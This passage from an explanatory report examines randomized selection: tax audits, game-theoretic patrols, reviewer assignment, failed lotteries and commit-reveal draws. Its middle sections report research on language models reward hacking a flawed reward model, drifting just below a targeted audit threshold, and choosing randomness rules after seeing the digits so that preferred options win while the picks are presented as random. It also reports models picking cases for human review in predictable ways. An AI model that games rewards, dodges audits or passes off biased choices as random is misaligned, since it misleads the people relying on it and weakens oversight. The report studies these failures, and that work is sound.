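An equal lottery among claimants would remove the disparity in audit rates by design, but it would waste many audits on correct returns. The simulations suggest a less drastic remedy: keep targeting audits but change what they target, and keep checking the results with random audits.

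The IRS has also tried AI in the random part of the programme. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency had piloted an AI method for choosing the research sample without documenting its key components and technical specifications. Nobody can reweight the results properly without knowing how the method set each return's chance of selection. In March 2026 GAO made eight recommendations about the agency's use of AI generally, and the IRS accepted all of them. The IRS listed 126 uses of AI, up from 10 in August 2022, and left 65 of them out of public reporting because they were sensitive or still at the research stage, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

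### Patrols computed from game theory

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software in August 2007 to randomize their road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The software, called ARMOR, is designed for an attacker who can watch the patrols for weeks, learn how often each place is patrolled, and then choose a target. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008) that the probabilities have to reflect each target's value, so giving every target the same probability is usually wrong.

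Suppose one dog team guards two terminals. An attack does damage of 8 at the busy terminal and 2 at the quiet one, unless the team is there, in which case it does none. If the team chooses by tossing a fair coin, the attacker picks the busy terminal and does expected damage of 4. If the team goes to the busy terminal 80% of the time, the expected damage is 1.6 at either terminal. No other split does better, because guarding one terminal more often makes the other a better target.

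ARMOR also let officers override the schedule and warned them when their changes made it too predictable. Similar software followed for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, and for Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. The Boston system, called PROTECT, no longer assumed that an attacker always finds the best target, only that an attacker is more likely to choose a better one.

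Whether these schedules prevent attacks is almost impossible to test. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that a year without one shows nothing, and no agency assigned some airports at random to the software and others to ordinary scheduling. The evaluations rely on expert opinion and on calculations inside the same game that produced the schedules. *PROTECT: A Deployed Game Theoretic System to Protect the Ports of the United States* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) also compares the new patrols with those that staff had planned by hand, and reports an assessment of the port by a team of mock attackers. This is good evidence that the software made patrols less predictable, but weak evidence about real attackers, because the designers had to guess their aims and knowledge.

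The Rajasthan trial is the better test of surprise patrols because drunk drivers are common enough to count. But the drivers there had met few checkpoints before and learned from experience, while the airport model assumes an opponent who already knows the odds. In simulations, the best schedule depended on whether drivers understood the crackdown from the start, so the trial can't replace a test at an airport.

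### Assigning reviewers to papers

Large computer-science conferences use software to match thousands of papers with reviewers. It gives each pair a similarity score, based partly on the subjects of the reviewer's work and partly on bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. It then finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who has promised a friend a good review, or who wants to get a rival's paper rejected, can bid high on that paper and will probably get it.

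Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, put a cap on the chance of any pairing. The method has two steps:

1. Find the chance of each reviewer–paper pair that makes the expected total similarity as high as possible. Every paper must get enough reviewers, nobody may get too many papers, and no pair may exceed the cap. This is a linear programme, like the one for equalizing a lender's error rates.
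2. Draw one complete assignment in which every pair comes up with exactly the chance from the first step.

Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and the two best matches have similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The first would normally always get the paper, but if each reviewer's chance of being assigned it is capped at 50%, each gets it half the time. The average similarity then falls to 0.85, about 94% of the best. In tests on data from past conferences, Jecmen and colleagues found that a 50% cap kept over 90% of the best possible total similarity.

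The cap does not detect manipulation, and it limits only one pairing of reviewer and paper at a time. A reviewer with three friends who had each submitted a paper would still have an 87.5% chance of being assigned at least one of those papers, if the draws were independent. The researchers also wanted to keep associated reviewers from being assigned to the same paper. They proved that controlling such joint probabilities is NP-hard in general, but found a fast method for the practical case in which reviewers fall into separate groups, such as institutions.

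A lower similarity score matters only if it produces worse reviews. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, examined this using data from a privacy workshop and the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, both of which had randomized reviewer assignments. Because chance had given some reviewers papers they would not otherwise have received, the researchers could estimate how other assignment rules would have performed. They found that randomizing lowered review quality only marginally. They measured quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which are a rough guide to how good a review is, and a colluding reviewer could lie about them.

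OpenReview, the platform that many AI conferences use to manage submissions, now offers randomized assignment in its matching software. Randomness also protects reviewers' anonymity. If a conference assigns reviewers by a fixed rule and publishes its scores and code, anyone can recompute who reviewed what. Randomized assignment prevents this only while the seed stays secret, so a conference that wanted outsiders to check the whole draw would need another way to hide its reviewers.

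### Auditing a language model during training

In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues tested random audits on language models in training (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*). Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers in place of human judges. These scores have flaws that training exploits. One reward model in the study favoured confident detail but couldn't check facts. After training against it, a small model invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in answer to 97% of test questions, up from 83%.

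The researchers then added audits. With some probability, two larger and more accurate reward models rescored an answer. The more accurate score replaced the flawed one, and if the gap between the scores was large, the answer also received a penalty proportional to it. In three of the conditions, the audit probability multiplied by the size of the penalty equaled 1. A standard economic model of crime predicts that such combinations deter equally, as they did in the model of applicants who fake their scores.

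They did not deter equally here. The table shows how often two independent judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training:

| Audit rule | Share of answers audited | Fine | Audits per run, roughly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 6,000 | 67.2% |
| Random, in between | 5% | 20 | 15,000 | 70.8% |
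| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 61,000 | 71.4% |
| Random, corrected score only | 5% | none | 15,000 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 25,000 | 73.1% |

Rare, severe audits did little better than no audits. The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. But raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added only 0.6 points, so the middle rule, at 5%, gave the most improvement per audit of the three.

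Wang and colleagues think part of the reason is how training works. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate covered about ten of them, and a few enormous fines dominated the update. A model in training adjusts only to the scores its answers receive, whereas a firm can read about a large fine and change its behaviour without paying one. The finding is therefore useful to developers but is weak evidence on whether governments should prefer frequent small fines.

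The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the flawed reward model gave it a much higher score than a second reward model from a different developer did. They produced the highest win rate, but their lead over random audits at 5% was within the margin of error, and they checked more answers. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% as the model's answers changed. Per thousand audits, the random and targeted rules raised the win rate by about the same amount, 0.28 and 0.26 percentage points. Unlike a targeted rule, a random rule also keeps the audit rate fixed.

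A model can also learn to stay just below a known threshold. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. Economists find the same pattern among taxpayers, who report incomes just under a tax threshold. The difference between the two audit rules was not quite statistically significant, and the model had not learned to escape audits altogether, since the audit rate rose. The experiment also used models with one to two billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and tested audits on only one pairing of model and reward model. A more capable model might find the threshold faster.

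## Laboratory tests of random choice by language models

Police forces, tax offices and conferences use ordinary software or lottery machines for their random draws. Companies now also give inspection and sorting work to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks through other software, and a user can tell an agent in one sentence to pick some cases at random. Tests published since late 2025 show that language models mostly can't do this, even though they write by sampling each word from a weighted list. A newer model comes close to the right rate, but does so by making predictable choices.

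### Favourite numbers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 78% of the time. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 97% of the time, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 more than half the time.

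Newer models also favour some options when asked to choose at random. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times for each of 200 tasks, with reasoning mode off. In some cases one option got 97% of the choices, compared with the 25% expected from an equal draw among four. On a scale from 0 (the same answer every time) to 1 (a perfectly even spread), Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 on the English text tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11.

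*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports the broadest test, which collected 1,000 numbers from each of 11 models for each of 15 probability distributions. When every number came from a separate request, ten models failed all 15 distributions and the other passed one. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single answer, the best model passed six.

Long answers do better because the model can see its earlier numbers and compensate, but the draws are then no longer independent. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked five models for ten answers at a time, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Most of the models produced exactly one "1" in nearly every set of ten. Independent draws would do so in only about 35% of sets.

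Zhao and colleagues also had models write 1,000 descriptions of people, with target shares for sex and ethnicity based on US census figures. GPT-4o made 75% of them men, against a target of 49.5%, and included no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%. A citizens' panel drawn this way would have too many men and no Hispanic members.

### Right odds, wrong draws

Models fail differently when the chances are unequal. Yang and Zhang told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice in 100 requests. At 49% it still almost always answered "0", and just above 50% it almost always answered "1". All eight models they tested behaved like this. If one of them ran a weighted lottery between two people with chances of 51% and 49%, the first would win nearly every time, so the result would be almost the same as always choosing the person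 with the top score.

In two studies, models were given or worked out the correct probabilities but did not follow them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time, another 30%, and the remaining two only three times in total. With equal probabilities, each server would have been chosen about 256 times. Yang and Zhang gave five models a gene-sequencing problem in which the best policy is to answer "A" 40% of the time. All five worked out this policy but almost never answered "A".

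Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the same distribution in one request, it gave 70% and 30%. They tried eight ways of asking for a single draw, including one that walked the model through a sampling algorithm. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the answers differed from the target distribution by 0.43 to 0.52 on average, compared with 0.03 when the model only had to describe the distribution. The algorithm didn't help because it starts with a random number, which the model also had to make up.

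The cause is how these models produce words. A model scores each possible next word, and the software turns the gap between two scores into odds by raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the gap. A 70–30 draw needs a gap of about 0.85. On some targets the gap was more than 14, which makes the top-scoring word over a million times as likely as the runner-up, so the random draw almost always picks it. Users can flatten the odds with a setting called temperature, which divides the gap, but reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows no more than 2.

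Training a model to follow instructions makes it worse at random choice. Jang and colleagues compared the raw and instruction-trained versions of three models, and the average miss rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.54. Yang and Zhang suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer. That may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three models, Mistral 7B, got worse even though its developer describes no reinforcement learning in its training.

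### When the model prefers one of the options

A bias towards 42 is unrelated to anything at stake, but *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested choices in which the model rated one option more highly than the other. Models scored 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100, and in separate conversations a group of friends asked them to pick between two of the activities completely at random.

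For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Giving the model a tool that returned the exact time, whose last digits could serve as random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53. The model often read the digits first and then decided what they meant. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in one example. It had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In two runs it applied different rules to the digits, so that the climb was chosen both times. Choosing the rule after seeing the digits has the same effect as drawing repeatedly, but needs only one draw.

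A coin-flip tool cut GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14, probably because the model rarely departs from a rule as obvious as heads for the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues can't rule out that the models were picking what they judged best for the friends. That would be kinder, but it would still bring in the reasons that, on Stone's account, a lottery exists to exclude. The models mostly presented their picks as random, so the friends would not have known that they weren't.

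### Sending 1% of requests to human review

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) conducted the most thorough study of an oversight task, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They gave four models fictional customer requests, one at a time, and a policy of sending about 1% to a human reviewer, "selected at random, independently of their content". Each request had a one-sentence summary and usually an identifier, a long code that databases attach to a record. The models had reasoning switched on and couldn't see one another's decisions.

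The table shows how many of 1,008 requests with ordinary identifiers each model sent to review. The last column comes from a later test in which the researchers supplied a random number with each request.

| Model | Sent to review, no number supplied | Answers that followed a supplied number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 1,008 | 1,008 of 1,008 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 1,008 | 1,008 of 1,008 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 1,008 | 1,007 of 1,008 |
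| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 1,008 | 1,004 of 1,008 |

A true 1% draw would have sent about ten, and would send two or fewer only about once in 400 attempts. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the results from Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it could explain Luna's four.

GPT-6 Sol sent roughly the right share of requests to review, but its choices depended on a fixed feature of the identifier, which a manager who checked only the rate would have missed. The researchers worked out a rule from Sol's earlier answers and tested it on 1,008 new requests. Sol sent 17 of the 18 requests that fit the rule to review and none of the other 990. Its rate was roughly right only because ordinary identifiers are random. With another common kind of identifier, it sent 37 of 48 requests to review, and when the researchers wrote the same identifiers in a different format, it sent none.

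The other models' rare selections followed similar patterns. In an earlier test with specially chosen identifiers and request numbers, the four models made 78 selections in 2,304 answers, and each selection fitted a simple numerical rule. So a model's draw could fail by selecting at the wrong frequency or by being predictable, and a model that passed a frequency check could still be predictable.

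Changing the instructions did not fix this. When the researchers told the models not to use the identifier or any other field, none of them selected anything in 96 answers. A truly random draw would also have had about a 50% chance of selecting nothing across all 96, since the targets were 1% and 0.5%. But Sol had sent 20 of the same requests to review before the ban, so the ban seems to have removed its way of selecting requests without giving it another.

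The models did much better when the researchers supplied a random number. Each request included a field called random_draw, which held a random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions on how to use it. The correct use was to send a request to review only if its number was below 0.01. Each of the four models sent all six requests with numbers below 0.01 to review. The models made only five mistakes, all by sending requests that should not have gone to review. Claude Sonnet 5 sent one with a number just over the threshold, at 0.0114, and Gemini 3.8 Flash sent four with numbers above 0.99.

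### Agents that share an input

Choosing by a fixed feature causes another problem when many agents decide at once. Ezaki and colleagues put agents in groups of four, with each agent run as a separate request to the same model. Without communicating, each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's goal was for a third of its members to take part. The instructions did not ask for random choices. The loss was the squared difference between the share who took part and one third. If each agent independently takes part with probability 1/3, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3) ÷ 4, or about 0.056.

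In one version every agent saw its own random identifier, and in another all four saw the same one. Each row of the table covers 64 groups:

| Model | Identifier | Agents taking part | Groups in which all four chose alike | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Own | 36% | 13% | 0.041 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Shared | 36% | 91% | 0.211 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Own | 30% | 20% | 0.047 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shared | 32% | 88% | 0.192 |
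| GPT-6 Luna | Own | 36% | 14% | 0.051 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Shared | 36% | 33% | 0.092 |

Sharing an identifier barely changed how often an agent took part, so testing agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But in nearly all the Sol and Gemini groups, every agent made the same choice, and the groups' loss was higher than the 0.111 they would have had if nobody ever took part. The problem also arose when four different identifiers came from the same moment and so began with the same digits. In that case, 95% of the Sol agents and 93% of the Gemini agents took part.

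The researchers then told each agent to take part at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. When agents shared an identifier, they still all made the same choice in 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. Giving each agent its own random number solved the problem, as it had in the review task. In all 768 answers, agents of all three models took part exactly when their number was below 1/3.

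Agents from different developers may not choose independently either. Given the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and the two Gemini models in the study made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with about 53% for independent draws. The researchers did not test groups that mixed models.

If hiring agents behaved this way, lotteries could bring back systemic exclusion, because agents that applied the same rule to the same application number would all reject the same people. Nobody has tested hiring agents for this, and the effect would probably be weaker than in these groups. When Ezaki and colleagues relabelled the shared identifier as belonging to a record rather than to the agent, the share of Sol groups that chose alike fell to 59%, and the Gemini agents mostly stopped taking part. Across the whole project, 21 of the 89 predictions the researchers fixed in advance failed, so the rules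 a model uses in one setting don't reliably predict the rules it will use in another.

### Moving the draw out of the model

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams at New York University in which a voice agent was told to pick one of eight case studies at random. In the first week, it picked a case about the property company Zillow in six of seven exams. With that case removed, it picked one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. The following term, ordinary code drew the case instead and passed it to the agent. Over 37 exams, all eight cases came up, none more than eight times.

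Partial remedies are less dependable. A model can write and run its own random-number code, but Gu and colleagues found the code usually didn't set a seed. The environment that ran it apparently started from the same state each time, so the results repeated. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock worked for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes skipped this step.

A model can also write a string of random characters and use it as a seed. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that such strings were biased in all six models tested, and that Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. Having the model write two strings and compare them character by character gave the closest match to the target frequencies in 24 of 25 tests. This improves the frequencies, but it doesn't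 make the result hard to predict or let an outsider check where it came from.

The sounder design uses ordinary code to fix what each number means and then generate a fresh random number for each decision. The model then can't choose the rule after seeing the number, as GPT-5.5 did when it read the clock. The code can also make the selection, leaving the model to do tasks that require reading, such as deciding which requests are eligible. If outsiders need to trust the number, it should come from a source that the organisation doesn't control.

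When the model itself must act on a supplied number, there is little evidence that it does so reliably for very rare selections. Only six of the 1,008 supplied numbers fell below 0.01, and a model that ignored one low number in five would still have caught all six about a quarter of the time. An earlier test is more reassuring, because half of its numbers were low by design and the four models followed 383 of 384. But it reused 48 short invented requests, and none of the tests involved tools, long histories or real customers. An organisation can easily check for missed selections by having the code list the low numbers and compare the list with the requests that reached a reviewer.

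## Draws that failed or could not be checked

Giving an AI agent a random number helps only if the software that produces the number works and nobody has tampered with it. Ordinary lotteries have failed because of both faulty software and tampering, and some draws that were probably honest could not be proved so. None of the cases below involved AI, but an organisation that draws lots using a model's scores would rely on the same kind of software and staff.

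### The visa lottery of 2011

The US State Department holds a yearly lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, open to people from countries that send few migrants to the United States. Almost 15 million people entered the draw for 2012 during a 30-day window. The rules required the department to number the entries in each region as they arrived, shuffle them by computer, and take winners from the top of the shuffled list.

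The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Entrants soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days, and the department closed the results page on 5 May, after about 22,000 winners had seen it. Those two days produced 98% of the winners, compared with the 7% or so expected if entries had arrived evenly.

The appeals court's judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012) explains that a new program for the second step did not shuffle the entries. It took them in the order the database had stored them, which was almost the order of arrival. The other 2% of winners were picked because the database left gaps when entries arrived very fast and later filled those gaps with newer entries.

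In *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*, Geisel (2011), the department's deputy inspector general, traced the failure to poor testing. He reports that the department had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years before asking a contractor to write a replacement. The same contractor developed, tested and ran it. The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but a program that takes the earliest entries passes both checks. The firm that ran the old program didn't know about the new one and was still preparing for the draw.

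The department declared the result void and drew again in July, and most of the original winners lost. Some of them sued to keep their places. Their complaint resembles that of someone who wins a coin toss and then loses the prize when the coin is tossed again. The judges replied that the first draw was unlawful because nobody had shuffled the entries, and that reinstating its winners would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second. A dishonest organiser also discards results and draws again, but the department did so openly, and entrants had already spotted the reason.

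They had no such check on the second draw. Kroll and colleagues found that the lottery software apparently took its random numbers from the operating system, so running it again would produce different winners. Reading or testing the code can't fix that, but their proposed redesign, which computes the draw from a seed, would. The doubt can endanger winners, because some people suspect that the American government chooses them, and they may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators.

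### Hot Lotto

Eddie Tipton worked in security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplies number-picking computers to American state lotteries, and he wrote the software that drew the numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), describes an altered file on Wisconsin's machines. The file changed how the program ran only if the draw fell on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, on a Wednesday or Saturday, after 8 p.m. It then used facts an insider could know beforehand, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game, to compute the seeds that determined the winning numbers.

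Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton gave him index cards with sets of numbers to play in Wisconsin's draw of 29 December 2007. One set won a $2 million jackpot.

The association sent its software to outside experts for checking, but the file they received was not the altered one. According to Rhodes, Tipton said the two files had the same size and the same checksum, a short code for detecting changes in a file. Certifying a program doesn't show that the certified program is the one running. Kroll and colleagues describe the same problem in American elections, where officials have used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the approved version.

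The fraud came to light because a winning ticket went unclaimed, not through an audit. The Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, reproduced on FindLaw, describes a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot drawn on 29 December 2010. Nobody claimed it for almost a year. Then a Canadian man said he had bought the ticket, but his account didn't match the shop's video. Lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket about an hour before the deadline and withdrew the claim after the lottery refused to pay. Investigators released the video in October 2014, and an employee of the Maine lottery identified the buyer as Tipton.

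By then Iowa had retired and wiped the machines it used in 2010, so its prosecutors had no altered code to show the jury that convicted him in 2015. Wisconsin had kept its machines in locked storage. An expert found four past Wisconsin draws that met the file's conditions, recreated them on the original computers and got the same winning numbers.

In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court held that the state had brought its tampering charge too late (*State v. Tipton*, 2017, Justia). By then the Wisconsin evidence mattered more. That month Tipton pleaded guilty to the Wisconsin charges and agreed to a plea in Iowa (Boshart, 2017, *Plea deal reached in lottery scam that included Iowa, other states*). He admitted cheating four states out of $2.2 million, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years (AP, *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*).

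Before each draw, Iowa officials tossed a coin to choose between two number-generating computers. This safeguard could protect the lottery only if at least one of the computers was not rigged, but one person had written the software for both.

### The 1969 draft lottery and the limits of statistics

In December 1969 the United States drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 dates into capsules and drew them one by one. Men whose birthdays were drawn first were called up first. Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly, so dates late in the year tended to come out early.

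The published list showed this. In a fair draw, each month's dates should have an average place of about 183.5, and chance typically shifts the average for a 31-day month by about 18 places. December's average was 121.5, more than three times that distance from the middle. One extreme month out of twelve might still be chance, but every month from January to June averaged above the middle and every month from July to December below it. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as a physical draw that failed without tampering. They say men born in the early months were called up disproportionately often, but the list shows the opposite.

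Statisticians could detect this bias because the draw had 366 published results, each tied to a month that should have made no difference. The visa lottery similarly had about 100,000 winners with known application dates. Such tests also depend on choosing the right trait. The visa contractor, for example, counted winners by region and found nothing wrong.

Tipton's method was much harder to detect statistically. Between December 2007 and December 2010, the altered file controlled only four of about 310 Wisconsin draws, and the numbers it produced looked ordinary. The pattern was in the dates of the wins, and it could be seen only after someone connected winners in several states. ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged* reports that six payouts linked to the case all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December, which are the 327th and 363rd days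 of a non-leap year.

Small biases also take many draws to detect. If an organiser tilts a 50–50 draw so that one side wins 55% of the time, that side wins an average of 11 out of 20 draws instead of 10, which nobody would notice. An auditor using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would need about 780 draws for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt.

No test of a single result can show whether a draw was honest, because any winner could come from an honest draw or a crooked one. If the organiser's nephew wins, an onlooker has good reason to be suspicious because of the organiser's motive, even though the nephew would have had the same chance as a stranger in an honest equal lottery.

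### The audits of James Comey and Andrew McCabe

James Comey and his deputy, Andrew McCabe, led the FBI when it investigated Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Trump's administration fired them both. The Internal Revenue Service later selected Comey's 2017 tax return and McCabe's 2019 return for its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of taxpayers. The *New York Times* first reported the audits in July 2022, and many people suspected revenge.

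The case for foul play in the Comey and McCabe audits seemed to rest on the odds. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* gives the reported odds of selection for each man as between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 30,000. The *Times* put the odds of the programme picking both at about 1 in 82 million, according to CPA Academy's *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits*.

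But the programme samples some taxpayers far more heavily than others. It divides them into 88 groups, and the group most likely to be selected had a chance of 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019, as The Washington Times (2022) reported from the inspector general's review. If both men were in that group, their joint odds were about 1 in 28,000, nearly 3,000 times higher than 1 in 82 million. Observers quoted by Tax Notes thought both men's tax affairs might have raised their chances, but privacy law stops the IRS from discussing their cases.

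Even exact odds for these two men would exaggerate the coincidence, because Trump had many critics and an audit of any two of them would have looked suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that he had 100 prominent critics and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random audit over the period. The chance of the programme picking two particular critics would be one in a million, but the chance of it picking at least two of the 100 would be about 1 in 200.

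TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, could examine the draw itself. According to The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report*, the IRS had drawn more than 10,900 returns using recorded seeds. A contractor who had no part in the original draw repeated it with the same seeds, and the two samples matched return by return. TIGTA also found no code that would force the selection of a particular taxpayer.

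The IRS later cut the samples to 4,000 returns because it didn't have enough staff to audit so many people. It used new seeds for the cut, and nobody recorded them beforehand, so someone could have tried several seeds and kept one that left a chosen person in the sample.

This would have taken little effort. If every return had the same chance of surviving the cut, that chance was about 37%, so an insider who tried five seeds would have had about a 90% chance of finding one that kept a particular person. But the insider could only have kept someone whom the first draw had already selected, and the evidence for that first draw is good.

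TIGTA found no misconduct and referred the choice of seeds to its investigators. Eric Toder, a former Treasury tax official, said in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* that nobody could rule out tampering at that stage, though he was "99.99 percent sure" there had been none. His confidence is reasonable, but it rests on his judgement of the people involved. A seed recorded in advance would have let investigators check the second draw as they had checked the first.

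The review also found a programming error dating from 2010. For most returns, the software went back to an earlier point in its file of random numbers instead of moving to the next number, so the returns it selected were not exactly those the sampling plan called for. Repeating the draw had not revealed the error because the copy of the program contained it too. A successful rerun shows that a particular program and seed produced the result, but someone still has to compare the program with the published rule.

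### Judges assigned by lot

Courts assign judges at random to stop anyone from choosing the judge, so litigants need to trust the draw. Polish courts have assigned judges with software run by the Ministry of Justice since 2018, when the justice minister was also the country's chief prosecutor. The ePaństwo Foundation, a civil-society group, asked to see the algorithm and the source code, and the ministry refused. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information.

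A Polish litigant who doubts an assignment would need the code, evidence that this code was on the machine, and evidence of the random numbers it used. The Hot Lotto fraud shows that the program under review may not be the one on the machine, and the visa lottery shows that even code that isn't rigged can fail to record its random numbers.

In the United States, a federal trial court can run its case-assignment software exactly as the rules require and still let a plaintiff pick the judge, because the pool of judges can be too small. These courts cover districts, many of which have several divisions, and a plaintiff can often choose where to file. If a district has ten judges and assigns cases evenly across all of them, a plaintiff has a 10% chance of getting a particular judge. If the district instead assigns cases by division and that judge is the only one in a division, a plaintiff who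 files there has a 100% chance.

Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman studied forum shopping and judge shopping in lawsuits against the immigration policies of the Biden and Trump administrations. They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts but only conservatives chose individual judges, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). The federal courts' policy-making body tried to stop judge shopping in 2024 with a policy of assigning such cases across a whole district. They found that neither this policy nor a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. CASA*, has worked so far, though the evidence is still limited. They recommend assigning cases of national importance at random across the whole country, which would make the pool so large that where plaintiffs file would no longer matter.

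### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Cases | What outsiders could not check | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or equipment | Visa lottery, draft lottery | Whether the draw had mixed the entries | Patterns among many results |
| Insider tampering | Hot Lotto | Whether the approved program made the draw | A suspicious claim, a video and a tip |
| Unprovable honesty | Comey and McCabe audits, Polish courts | The seed or the code behind a result | Suspicion about who might benefit |
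| Badly chosen pool | American single-judge divisions | Nothing, since the pool is public | A comparison of where plaintiffs filed |

In both the draft lottery and the visa lottery, an honest organiser used a mechanism that failed to mix the entries. Better testing would have caught both failures, but it would not have stopped Tipton, because his program behaved correctly on almost every day of the year. Recording the seed beforehand would have settled most of the doubt about the tax audits, but it would not help when the pool contains only one judge.

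None of these cases was about whether the organisation carried out the result, the last thing an outsider needs to check, possibly because cheating at that stage is hard to detect. Educated Guesswork points out that an IRS that wanted to spare someone could decide not to audit a person the draw had selected, and the public would have no list that would reveal the omission.

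## Cryptographic methods for a draw that anyone can check

The IRS's second tax-audit draw was open to doubt because someone could have tried several seeds and kept the one whose result they preferred. A checkable draw needs a seed that nobody can choose or predict and that everyone can look up afterwards. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since about 1980, recently more for blockchains and online gambling than for public lotteries.

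### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits (zeros and ones), which people usually write as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. The same file always gives the same code, and the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer can calculate the code almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its code or to find two files with the same code.

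In a cryptographic commitment, Alice publishes the hash of a choice now and reveals the choice later. Anyone can then hash what she reveals to confirm that she didn't change it. But if the choice is only heads or tails, Bob can work it out before Alice reveals it by hashing both words and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, Alice adds a long random string, called a salt, before hashing. Karamuk and colleagues add a 32-byte salt to each private record in their audit protocol for the same reason.

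### Flipping a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. If Alice tosses it and reports the result, Bob has to take her word for it. With a hash function they can do it like this:

1. Alice picks 0 or 1 at random, adds a salt and sends Bob the hash.
2. Bob picks 0 or 1 and tells her.
3. Alice reveals her number and the salt, and Bob checks the hash.
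4. If the two numbers match, Alice gets the car. Otherwise Bob does.

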